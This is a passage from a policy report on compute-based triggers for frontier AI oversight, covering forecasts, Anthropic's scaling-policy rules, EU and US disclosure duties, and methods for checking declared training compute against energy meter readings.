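| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total so far | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within 0.5 OOM of the largest, new that year | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
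| Within 1 OOM of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

On the median figures, a regulator using a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have nearly 50 new models to oversee in 2028, compared with about 15 under the frontier-relative rule. The main advantage of a relative threshold is that it keeps this number stable. But a model's ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't fall because a rival has trained a larger one, so a relative threshold is better for detecting jumps than for controlling dangerous abilities.

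The forecast's intervals are too narrow. It relies on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. When Kumar and Manning gave smaller models a bigger share of compute (*k* between 0.5 and 0.7), the median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 rose from 165 to 359, beyond the top of the original interval.

Actual counts have been consistent with the forecast so far, though the comparison is incomplete. The forecast was for 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 and couldn't rule out another 22, which is consistent with the forecast of 45 by the end of the year. Only two models on that list were above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4, and GPT-4.5 if the higher estimates of its compute are right, brings the known total for 2025 to four, near the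 bottom of the forecast range.

No comparable public count exists for 2026. The median of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP looks high if most of Anthropic's models stayed below that threshold, and GPT-6 Astra is the only known candidate for the 10²⁷ row. Kumar and Manning also checked their model against 24 observed counts from 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell within its intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from the same years, so the check is weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

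Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI is also less confident that the number of models near the frontier will stay stable, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models within an order of magnitude of the largest run.

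### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic used an effective-compute trigger from 2023 until early 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of dangerous capabilities when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

1. On automated tests in risky domains, the model had gained the equivalent of at least 4 times the effective compute.
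2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using a weighted mix of relevant data such as code and science, but called the method an open research question. It measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for gains made after pretraining.

The two conditions are met at about the same time if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, since a developer then reaches a fourfold rise in 6.1 months. The calendar rule therefore mattered most when progress came from sources other than pretraining.

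Anthropic applied the rule to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model solved 64% of problems in an internal test of agentic coding, in which it edits and runs code to fix bugs or add features. Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model, had solved 38%. Anthropic nevertheless found that the new model represented less than a fourfold increase in effective compute, so the full protocol wasn't required.

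Anthropic tested the model anyway, on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work, and Britain's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version. The model crossed none of the "thresholds of concern" that Anthropic had set beforehand. If it had crossed one, a council of company officials and outside experts would have met to consider further tests or protections.

Epoch AI's estimates for the two models give some support to the claim that the rise was less than fourfold. They are based on test scores, so they resemble effective compute, and they differ by a factor of 2.3, but that is no larger than the method's typical error. It would be more worrying if the measurement was right, because the rule would then have been too lax to require testing despite a large gain in a risky skill. A developer could guard against this by forecasting each model's scores and running the full assessment whenever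 a score exceeded the forecast by a set margin.

The rule would have worked less well for reasoning models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, so a measure taken during pretraining would have shown almost no increase between them. Only the calendar condition would have triggered a new assessment.

Anthropic first set that condition at three months, then doubled it to six in October 2024 because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. It also admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that it couldn't confidently show that its models were below the danger level by the required safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic restated the fourfold rule when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, then dropped the rule when it completely rewrote the policy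 in February 2026.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases oversight on a schedule and on the company's judgement. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse any newly released model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also analyse a model in internal use within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic (2026) made a similar judgement about Claude Sonnet 5 in June, concluding that it didn't advance the company's capability frontier because larger Claude models were stronger.

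The new policy does contain one numerical trigger. Stricter protections apply if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally rises 9-fold in a year, it would rise 81-fold at the doubled rate. The baseline is the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Anthropic concedes that this threshold has been hard to put into practice.

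When the fourfold rule disappeared, outsiders lost little ability to check Anthropic, because they could never measure effective compute themselves. However, they did lose a specific threshold that Anthropic would have had to justify disregarding.

### Is compute a good enough filter?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to base rules on. Small models now often outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Better data and training methods account for much of this, and a model can also gain ability by doing more computation when it answers. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can justify a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over another number.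 Loose definitions of what counts as a FLOP also leave room for evasion.

Epoch AI, writing with policy staff at Google DeepMind in 2025, explained how newer training methods make the problem worse:

- **Reinforcement learning** can add far more ability per FLOP than pretraining. On a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored 77% to GPT-4o's 48%, probably with less than 10% more compute.
- **Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the usual count leaves out the large model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the original training compute.
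- **Synthetic data** took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining itself for Microsoft's phi-4. Developers also use models to filter data and to build whole training environments, as with Kimi K2, and most counting rules miss this work.
- **Reward models**, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, need compute of their own that nobody counts.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter. It would identify the models that regulators should know about and developers should test, and the test results would determine which protections are necessary. This filter needs a measure that is simple to obtain early. Effective compute and capability tests track risk more closely, but they are harder to measure, and capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Epoch AI's article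 largely agrees, since it still supports using compute to choose which models deserve scrutiny.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how many dangerous models a filter would miss than about how well compute predicts risk. Recent models provide some evidence for both sides.

The European threshold clearly misses DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero. Its reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3, so the total was about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold. Reinforcement learning still raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Any filter set at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed Anthropic's 2026 models, although one set at 10²⁵ would probably have caught the strongest of them. A low threshold can still work as a filter, but it would produce the long lists that Kumar and Manning forecast.

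Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pretraining compute is now outdated. They made it because later training usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the largest case they knew of among full-sized models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 assumes that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 100%. Heim and Koessler also considered compute thresholds hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute normally gets a weaker model. Distillation weakens that argument unless the count includes the teacher model's compute.

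Hooker instead proposes a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released, applied to an index of several risk measures rather than to compute alone. An index could catch the third test case, which most compute triggers miss, but calculating it requires a finished or nearly finished model. A percentile also selects the same share of models every year, so if every developer made a jump in the same year, the regulator would still examine only the top few.

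Better training methods also give regulators a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, while larger training runs give them a reason to raise it. If efficiency triples each year, a regulator would have to cut a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10²⁵ within two years to keep covering models of the same ability. To keep pace with the largest training runs, it would have to raise the threshold 25-fold over the same period. Regulators have to choose between these goals before they can set a sensible threshold.

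### Setting a growth trigger with noisy estimates

Growth is the compute-based trigger that tests most directly for a jump, but it depends on two estimates, and both can be wrong. If outsiders know each model's compute to Epoch AI's "Confident" standard (a factor of 3) and the errors are independent, the ratio of the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.41 orders of magnitude. Suppose that 5% of new models are real tenfold jumps and that the rest used twice as much compute as their predecessors, which is normal for models five months apart.

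| Apparent growth that sets off the alarm | Ordinary models that cause a false alarm | Tenfold jumps missed | Chance that a model exactly at this level is a real jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 23% | 17% | 4% |
| 6 times | 12% | 29% | 8% |
| 10 times | 4% | 50% | 18% |
| 20 times | 0.7% | 77% | 44% |

No limit in the table is satisfactory. A limit of 4 times catches most jumps but would raise about three false alarms a year among 15 frontier models, while a limit of 20 times misses three-quarters of jumps.

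The best limit depends on the costs. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed jump costs *M*, the regulator should act when the chance of a real jump exceeds:

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Asking a developer to confirm a figure takes little effort. If missing an extreme jump is 20 times as bad as asking needlessly, the regulator should ask whenever the chance of a jump is above about 5%, which corresponds to apparent growth of 4.3 times. Delaying a release is expensive for the developer and its customers. If missing a jump is only twice as bad as a needless delay, the regulator should delay a release only when the chance exceeds one in three, which corresponds to apparent growth of about 16 times.

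A single limit can't serve both purposes, so the regulator should respond in steps. If growth appears to be around 4 times, the regulator would ask the developer for its own compute figures and what those figures include. This should remove most of the noise. If the growth is confirmed, capability tests would follow, and only their results would justify restrictions or a delay.

Anthropic's old policy similarly used a quick preliminary check to decide whether a model needed a full assessment. A model just below a danger threshold could face a tighter limit than fourfold on further training. If the company couldn't show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. A regulator could apply the same principle to developers that refuse to disclose their compute by assuming the top of the estimated range.

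The limit should also depend on the time since the developer's last model. At fivefold yearly growth, a developer that keeps up with the trend reaches 4 times its last model's compute in about ten months. A fixed limit is acceptable if the aim is to test every generation regularly. To detect jumps, the regulator should multiply the limit by the growth expected since the last model, so that a fourfold limit becomes 9 times after six months and 20 times after a year.

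A trigger based on compute growth would miss a much stronger model trained with the same amount of compute, even if that compute were measured perfectly. The simplest safeguard is to require assessments on a fixed schedule, because they would then happen whatever caused the improvement. After the break in OpenAI's loss in February 2026, a rule requiring assessment of the company's best model every six months, including unreleased models, would have brought evaluators in by August, three months before OpenAI published the data.

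## Disclosure duties and how to check them

A trigger works only if someone has to report the figures behind it. Lawmakers have written two sets of reporting rules that barely overlap. Laws on AI models apply to developers and use training compute mainly to decide which models to cover. Energy rules apply to data centres and utilities and cover electricity use, whatever the computers are doing. The table lists the main schemes as of early December 2026.

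| Scheme | Who reports what | Who sees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers: models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with compute and energy on file | The European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers: safety framework, release reports, incidents | The public; the state for incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers: safety framework, incidents | The public; the state for incidents | Starts 1 January 2027 |
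| EU data-centre scheme | Operators of sites with 500 kW or more: energy, water, IT power | Governments; the public sees totals | In force |
| US Form EIA-872 | Operators of sites with 1 MW or more: energy use | The statistics agency; the public sees totals | Proposed |
| US Form 861 | Utilities: electricity sold to data centres | The statistics agency and the public | New law requires the change |
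| Large-load register of the grid operator PJM | Utilities: customers of 50 MW or more | Grid operator | Approved |

### Duties on developers

The AI Act is the only law on AI models in the table that requires developers to record training compute as a number. Under European Commission guidance, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use. The Commission's AI Office can demand this documentation, but the public can't.

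The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control. The presumption applies to cumulative training compute, and the provider can contest it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty extends to the planning stage, because developers allocate computing resources long before a large run begins. The Commission could therefore learn of a 100-day run about three months before it ends, much earlier than from any outside estimate.

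The duty applies to models that providers place on the EU market, so a model kept for internal use may not be covered. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Grok 4 came out a few weeks before the 2025 date, so the Commission may have no official figure for it.

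The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include an annex on training compute. Providers can estimate compute from their GPU use or by counting operations from the model's architecture, and the result must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If 30% marks a 90% interval, the ratio of two declared figures has a standard deviation of about 0.1 OOM, a quarter of that for Epoch AI's "Confident" outside estimates. In the earlier example, where ordinary models use twice as much compute as their predecessors, a fourfold limit would raise a false alarm for about 0.1% of ordinary models instead of 23%, and it would miss almost no tenfold jumps.

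Declared figures are comparable only if they count the same kinds of compute. The EU rules include the compute used to generate synthetic data, as Epoch AI notes. For a distilled model, they also include the compute used to train the larger original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge. If GPT-5 was distilled from GPT-4.5, its total under these rules could be about seven times the compute of its final training run.

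A company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider too. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original compute and the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. These limits look too high for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used about a fifth of the base model's compute to give R1-Zero most of its mathematical ability, so another company could have done the same to the published base model and stayed under the limit.

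California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

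None of this requires a developer to state how much compute a model took. SB 53 also wouldn't have required release reports for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which stayed below its threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Congress could override both state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The most important provision for monitoring would be a federal reporting duty, because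 pre-emption would otherwise remove the public frameworks and incident reports without replacing them.

### Duties on data centres and utilities

An EU regulation from 2024 requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report every year by 15 May. Operators report the site's IT power, total energy use and the share used by computing equipment, along with water use, waste heat and measures of server capacity. The public can see only national and EU-wide totals in the EU database. Operators don't have to separate AI from other computing, so if a site replaced web servers with training chips, its report would show only an increase in power and energy.

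The United States has relied on surveys of power companies. EIA (2025), a notice from the government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration, describes ten surveys of the organisations that produce, carry and sell electricity. In March 2026 the agency also began surveying data centres directly, in voluntary pilots. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). The questions covered electricity, site characteristics and server metrics. In an April letter to senators, the agency said it expected to finish the pilots by 30 September and described them as preparation for a mandatory survey.

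The national version appeared on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go every year to about 1,400 data centres with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. The official notice doesn't list the questions or state whether operators must answer them. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. Unless the survey collects server data, nobody could use the results to separate AI from other computing.

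Even a good questionnaire would be of limited use for oversight. Under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, the agency would publish only totals. The law also restricts the use of a company's answers to statistical purposes, so the agency couldn't pass a surprising figure to an AI regulator. The 2027 survey would collect data for 2026, so a run that began in January 2026 might enter a national total more than a year later.

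A law that President Trump signed on 3 December, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, may lead to more disclosure. The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) presents it mainly as permitting reform. The law also requires the agency to extend Form 861, a regular survey of utilities, to computing sites, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026) describes the duty in the Senate's version as separate reporting of electricity sold to data centres. The agency already publishes Form 861 data for individual utilities. If it does so for the new category, a small utility with one giant customer would in effect disclose that customer's consumption.

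Grid operators collect data to prevent blackouts. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that in July PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, proposed a register of large users whose power it could cut during shortages. Federal regulators have since approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to such a register, according to 商傳媒. The body that sets reliability standards for North American grids has proposed rules for computing loads of the same size.

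The most open scheme, the Data Center Oversight Act, is not yet law. Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the bill in late October, and it would have the Energy Information Administration publish information about existing and proposed data centres. In *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, Edwards (2026) reports that operators would have to disclose who owns a site and how much energy and water it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. Ownership alone wouldn't identify the developer using the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs.

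### The withdrawn US rules

The US government briefly required reporting on both models and sites. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 51,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak.

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry out the order. One would have required cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The other would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter on anything they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never completed either rule.

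The quarterly rule came closer to giving early warning of jumps than any current scheme does, because officials could have compared each planned run with the developer's last one and with the cluster it needed. But the order didn't count synthetic data, according to Epoch AI, and it didn't require energy figures, which officials could have used to check the other disclosures.

### Why the two kinds of rule don't meet

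The energy schemes cover most of the sites that matter for training. The next table shows the largest training run that a site at each reporting threshold could complete in 100 days, assuming H100s at 30% utilisation and 1.45 kW of IT power per chip.

| Reporting threshold | H100s | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kW (EU data-centre scheme) | 340 | 1.8×10²⁴ |
| 1 MW (Form EIA-872) | 690 | 3.5×10²⁴ |
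| 50 MW (PJM's register) | 34,000 | 1.8×10²⁶ |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s (2023 US order) | 51,000 | 2.6×10²⁶ |

A site just below 1 MW couldn't train a 10²⁵ FLOP model in that time. Even with B200s at 50% of their 8-bit peak, it would reach only about 9×10²⁴ FLOP. The proposed federal survey would therefore include any single US site that could train a model the EU presumes to be risky. The 50 MW register could miss a run ten times larger, since 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 27 MW.

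The schemes don't link electricity use to models. An energy official can't tell from the reports which developer used a site or how much of the power went to training, and an AI regulator with a compute figure doesn't automatically learn where the run took place. The definition of a data centre adds to the confusion. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a report from a US advocacy group, notes that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's projection of data-centre demand also covers telecoms sites and server rooms in small businesses. A surge in AI training would look smaller in such a broad total.

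No scheme in the first table requires a developer to compare a model's compute with that of the developer's previous model. The Commission could calculate the ratio from its own files, but officials in California and New York would need figures that their laws don't require.

A few extra questions would close much of the gap. Developers could list the sites and dates of each large training run in the documentation that the EU already requires. Data centres could report how much of their IT energy AI chips use, who rents those chips, and how much capacity they expect to add in the next year. American officials could add the questions about energy to Form EIA-872 while it is still a draft, but an AI regulator would need a separate legal right to see the answers.

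### Checking a declared run against the meter

With those links in place, a regulator could compare three figures for one site: the compute that the developer declares, the energy on the electricity meter, and the number of chips. Each converts to chip-hours:

chip-hours for the run = declared compute ÷ (peak performance × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)

chip-hours at work = metered energy ÷ power per chip

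chip-hours available = number of chips × hours

The chip-hours for the run shouldn't exceed the chip-hours at work, and neither should exceed the chip-hours available.

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 500 MW for 90 days:

500 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 1,080,000 MWh = 1,080 GWh

At 1.4 kW per H100, this is enough for about 357,000 chips running the whole time. The site's user declares a single training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At the efficiency assumed for Grok 4, that run explains about 330 GWh, or 109,000 of the chips. Other uses must explain the remaining 750 GWh. If there were none, and every chip had worked on the run at the same efficiency, the run would have reached:

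5×10²⁶ × 1,080 ÷ 330 ≈ 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP

On these assumptions, the declared figure could be too low by a factor of up to 3.3.

The developer might reply that the rest of the energy went to serving users. A regulator can check this against billing records. Suppose the chips served a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% of their peak speed. At two operations per parameter per token, 750 GWh would produce about 1,900 trillion tokens, or 21 trillion a day. If the developer billed for only a tenth of that, it would have to explain what the other chips were doing. Experiments and free users might account for some of the difference, so the regulator would need records of those too.

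The cap of 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP depends on the assumed efficiency. Across the range of chips, number formats and utilisation in the Grok 4 example, 1,080 GWh could yield anything from about 8×10²⁶ to 4.4×10²⁷ FLOP. Disclosing the chip type along with the chip count would remove much of this uncertainty. Even without that disclosure, the meter readings are enough to rule out the largest jumps. Under the most favourable of these assumptions, a run of 5×10²⁷ FLOP would need about 1,240 GWh, which is more than the site's total consumption.

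The EU's documentation allows a quicker check, because it covers both compute and energy. H100s running at full 8-bit speed could perform at most 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP with 330 GWh, so a declared 5×10²⁶ FLOP implies 30% utilisation, which is normal. If the developer had declared only a third of its compute but all of its energy, the implied utilisation would be a suspicious 10%. A developer that understated both figures in proportion would pass, so the energy figure should come from a meter that the developer doesn't control.

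Mismatches usually have several possible explanations, as the next table shows.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanations | Worrying explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Meter shows far more energy than the declared work needs | Chips idling; low utilisation; heavy use by customers | Undeclared training |
| Meter shows more energy than the declared chips can draw | Other equipment; inefficient cooling | Unlisted chips |
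| Declared work needs more energy than the meter shows | Newer chips; lower precision; power from the site's own turbines | Part of the run took place at an undeclared site |

At a site with its own gas plant, such as Colossus 2, a meter on the grid connection alone would miss much of the electricity used. The best place for the meter is on the supply to the computing equipment, where it measures power from every source. If a training run spans several sites, the regulator also has to add up their readings over the same dates.

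Small undeclared runs can go unnoticed within ordinary errors. If the developer's account of its energy use is accurate to 10%, up to 108 GWh of the 1,080 could go unexplained. At Grok 4's efficiency, that is enough for 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold and 16 times the EU's. The check is therefore good at detecting a run several times larger than declared, but may miss a modest run that uses very efficient methods.

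Chip counts also need checking. A regulator could compare them with sales records, delivery dates and the cooling equipment visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists concluded from its two case studies that permits, official timelines and company publications aren't reliable enough on their own, and there is no complete public list of data centres to start from.

### Who reports and who sees the figures

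| Who reports | What they know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every run, its compute and its purpose | Has the most reason to understate |
| Cloud provider | The customer, the chips and the hours rented | Sees only its own share of a run |
| Utility | Energy use over time | Doesn't know who uses the chips or for what |
| Evaluator inside the company | Job records and unreleased models | Depends on the company for access |
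| International body | Totals across countries | Depends on governments for data |

Developers have to be the main source of compute data, because only they know which chip-hours went into which model. Their reports become much more credible when someone with different incentives holds matching records. For developers that rent chips, cloud providers are the best candidates to hold those records. They bill by the hour, so they already keep most of the data, and they can report chip-hours without seeing the model or its training text.

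Reports from cloud providers fail as a check on developers in two situations. First, a developer could split a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP equally among six providers, and each would see about 8×10²⁵ FLOP, below a 10²⁶ threshold. To catch this, a regulator would have to collect reports on large customers whose use is well below the threshold and add up each customer's compute across providers. Second, Google and SpaceXAI train on their own chips, so the cloud provider's report would come from the developer itself. Utilities would then be the main independent check.

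Evaluators with offices and system access inside a company could see things that outside records don't show, such as a training run in progress, a falling pretraining loss or a model that the company uses but hasn't released. But a company could limit their access or come to treat them as staff, so they would need a legal right to see records of computing jobs and a duty to report to someone outside the company.

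National rules don't cover foreign sites. An international body could compare reports from several countries and check them against satellite estimates, but governments would be reluctant to give it exact figures for their leading developers. They might be more willing to report if it collected only growth ratios and totals, and asked for details when a figure looked unusual.

The most practical arrangement for now is for developers to declare each large training run to a national regulator before it starts, and for cloud providers and utilities to file their own records with the same regulator. The public would get less detail than the regulator.

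### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reason to keep compute figures secret, because a rival can combine a model's training compute with its test scores to work out how efficient the developer's methods are. For example, competitors learned from McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models how little compute such strong models need, though not how to build them. Exact plans for future runs would be even more sensitive.

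Regulators could publish each developer's compute in bands, so that the public could recognise an extreme jump without learning the exact figure. If each band were half an order of magnitude wide, a tenfold rise would always move a developer up exactly two bands, while a doubling would move it up one at most. Regulators could also wait until a model's release to publish, provided they had the figure earlier.

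Reporting the location and rough size of a large site adds little security risk, because they are hard to hide from anyone who buys satellite images. Disclosing network layouts, delivery schedules or the dates of unreleased runs is riskier, because these details would help a spy or a saboteur. A single government database holding all of this information would also be a tempting target, which is an argument for leaving detailed logs with the company and letting inspectors examine them there.

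Cost is a weak objection to having large developers report the size of their training runs, because reporting would cost far less than training. Based on the Energy Information Administration's estimate, each response to Form EIA-872 would take about 8.7 hours and cost about $830. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $9 million in computing alone, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $94 million.

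The objection is stronger for small training runs. A run at the EU's general-purpose threshold of 10²³ FLOP costs about $94,000, which a small start-up or a university could afford. Full technical documentation is a noticeable burden for them and would reveal almost nothing about jumps at the frontier. A one-line notice of the model's total compute would be enough, with fuller reports required only above 10²⁵ FLOP or after an unusual rise in a developer's compute.

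### Proposals to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for measures that go well beyond disclosure. *Pacing the Frontier* urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would require trustworthy figures on who is training what, because no country would slow down without evidence that others had done the same.

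Dario Amodei gave a more detailed plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require developers to assess the risks of their frontier models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block a risky training run. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

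Measurement matters most for the waiting period. Someone has to decide whether a model is "much stronger", and they can't do that from compute alone, as Anthropic's own small but capable models show. Outsiders also couldn't tell if a company broke the rule, because neither the building nor the electricity bill would look any different if the company were using the model internally rather than doing other work. Enforcement would depend almost entirely on the internal evaluators and on records of which model did what.

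A wait would also put a company that complies alone at a serious disadvantage. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a rival that ignored the rule would increase its own 1.6-fold in 60 days and nearly twofold in 90. These gains are small compared with the tenfold jumps that oversight is meant to catch, so they support the international effort the employees call for rather than doing nothing.

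David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Fixed costs for audits and legal staff do burden a small company more than Anthropic. High compute thresholds would reduce this problem, and the waiting period would do little to help the leaders because it would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model. The power to block training is harder to defend against Sacks's objection, because officials could use it against a newcomer based on an incumbent's warnings.

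Competition law is another obstacle. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Companies that exchanged training plans directly would invite more such claims. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk, because the companies wouldn't have to show their plans to one another.

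Disclosure doesn't depend on the rest of these proposals. A government that rejected waiting periods and blocking powers could still require developers to declare large runs and to give regulators the meter readings needed to check those declarations. This would cost little, and any later attempt to set a pace would need the same data.
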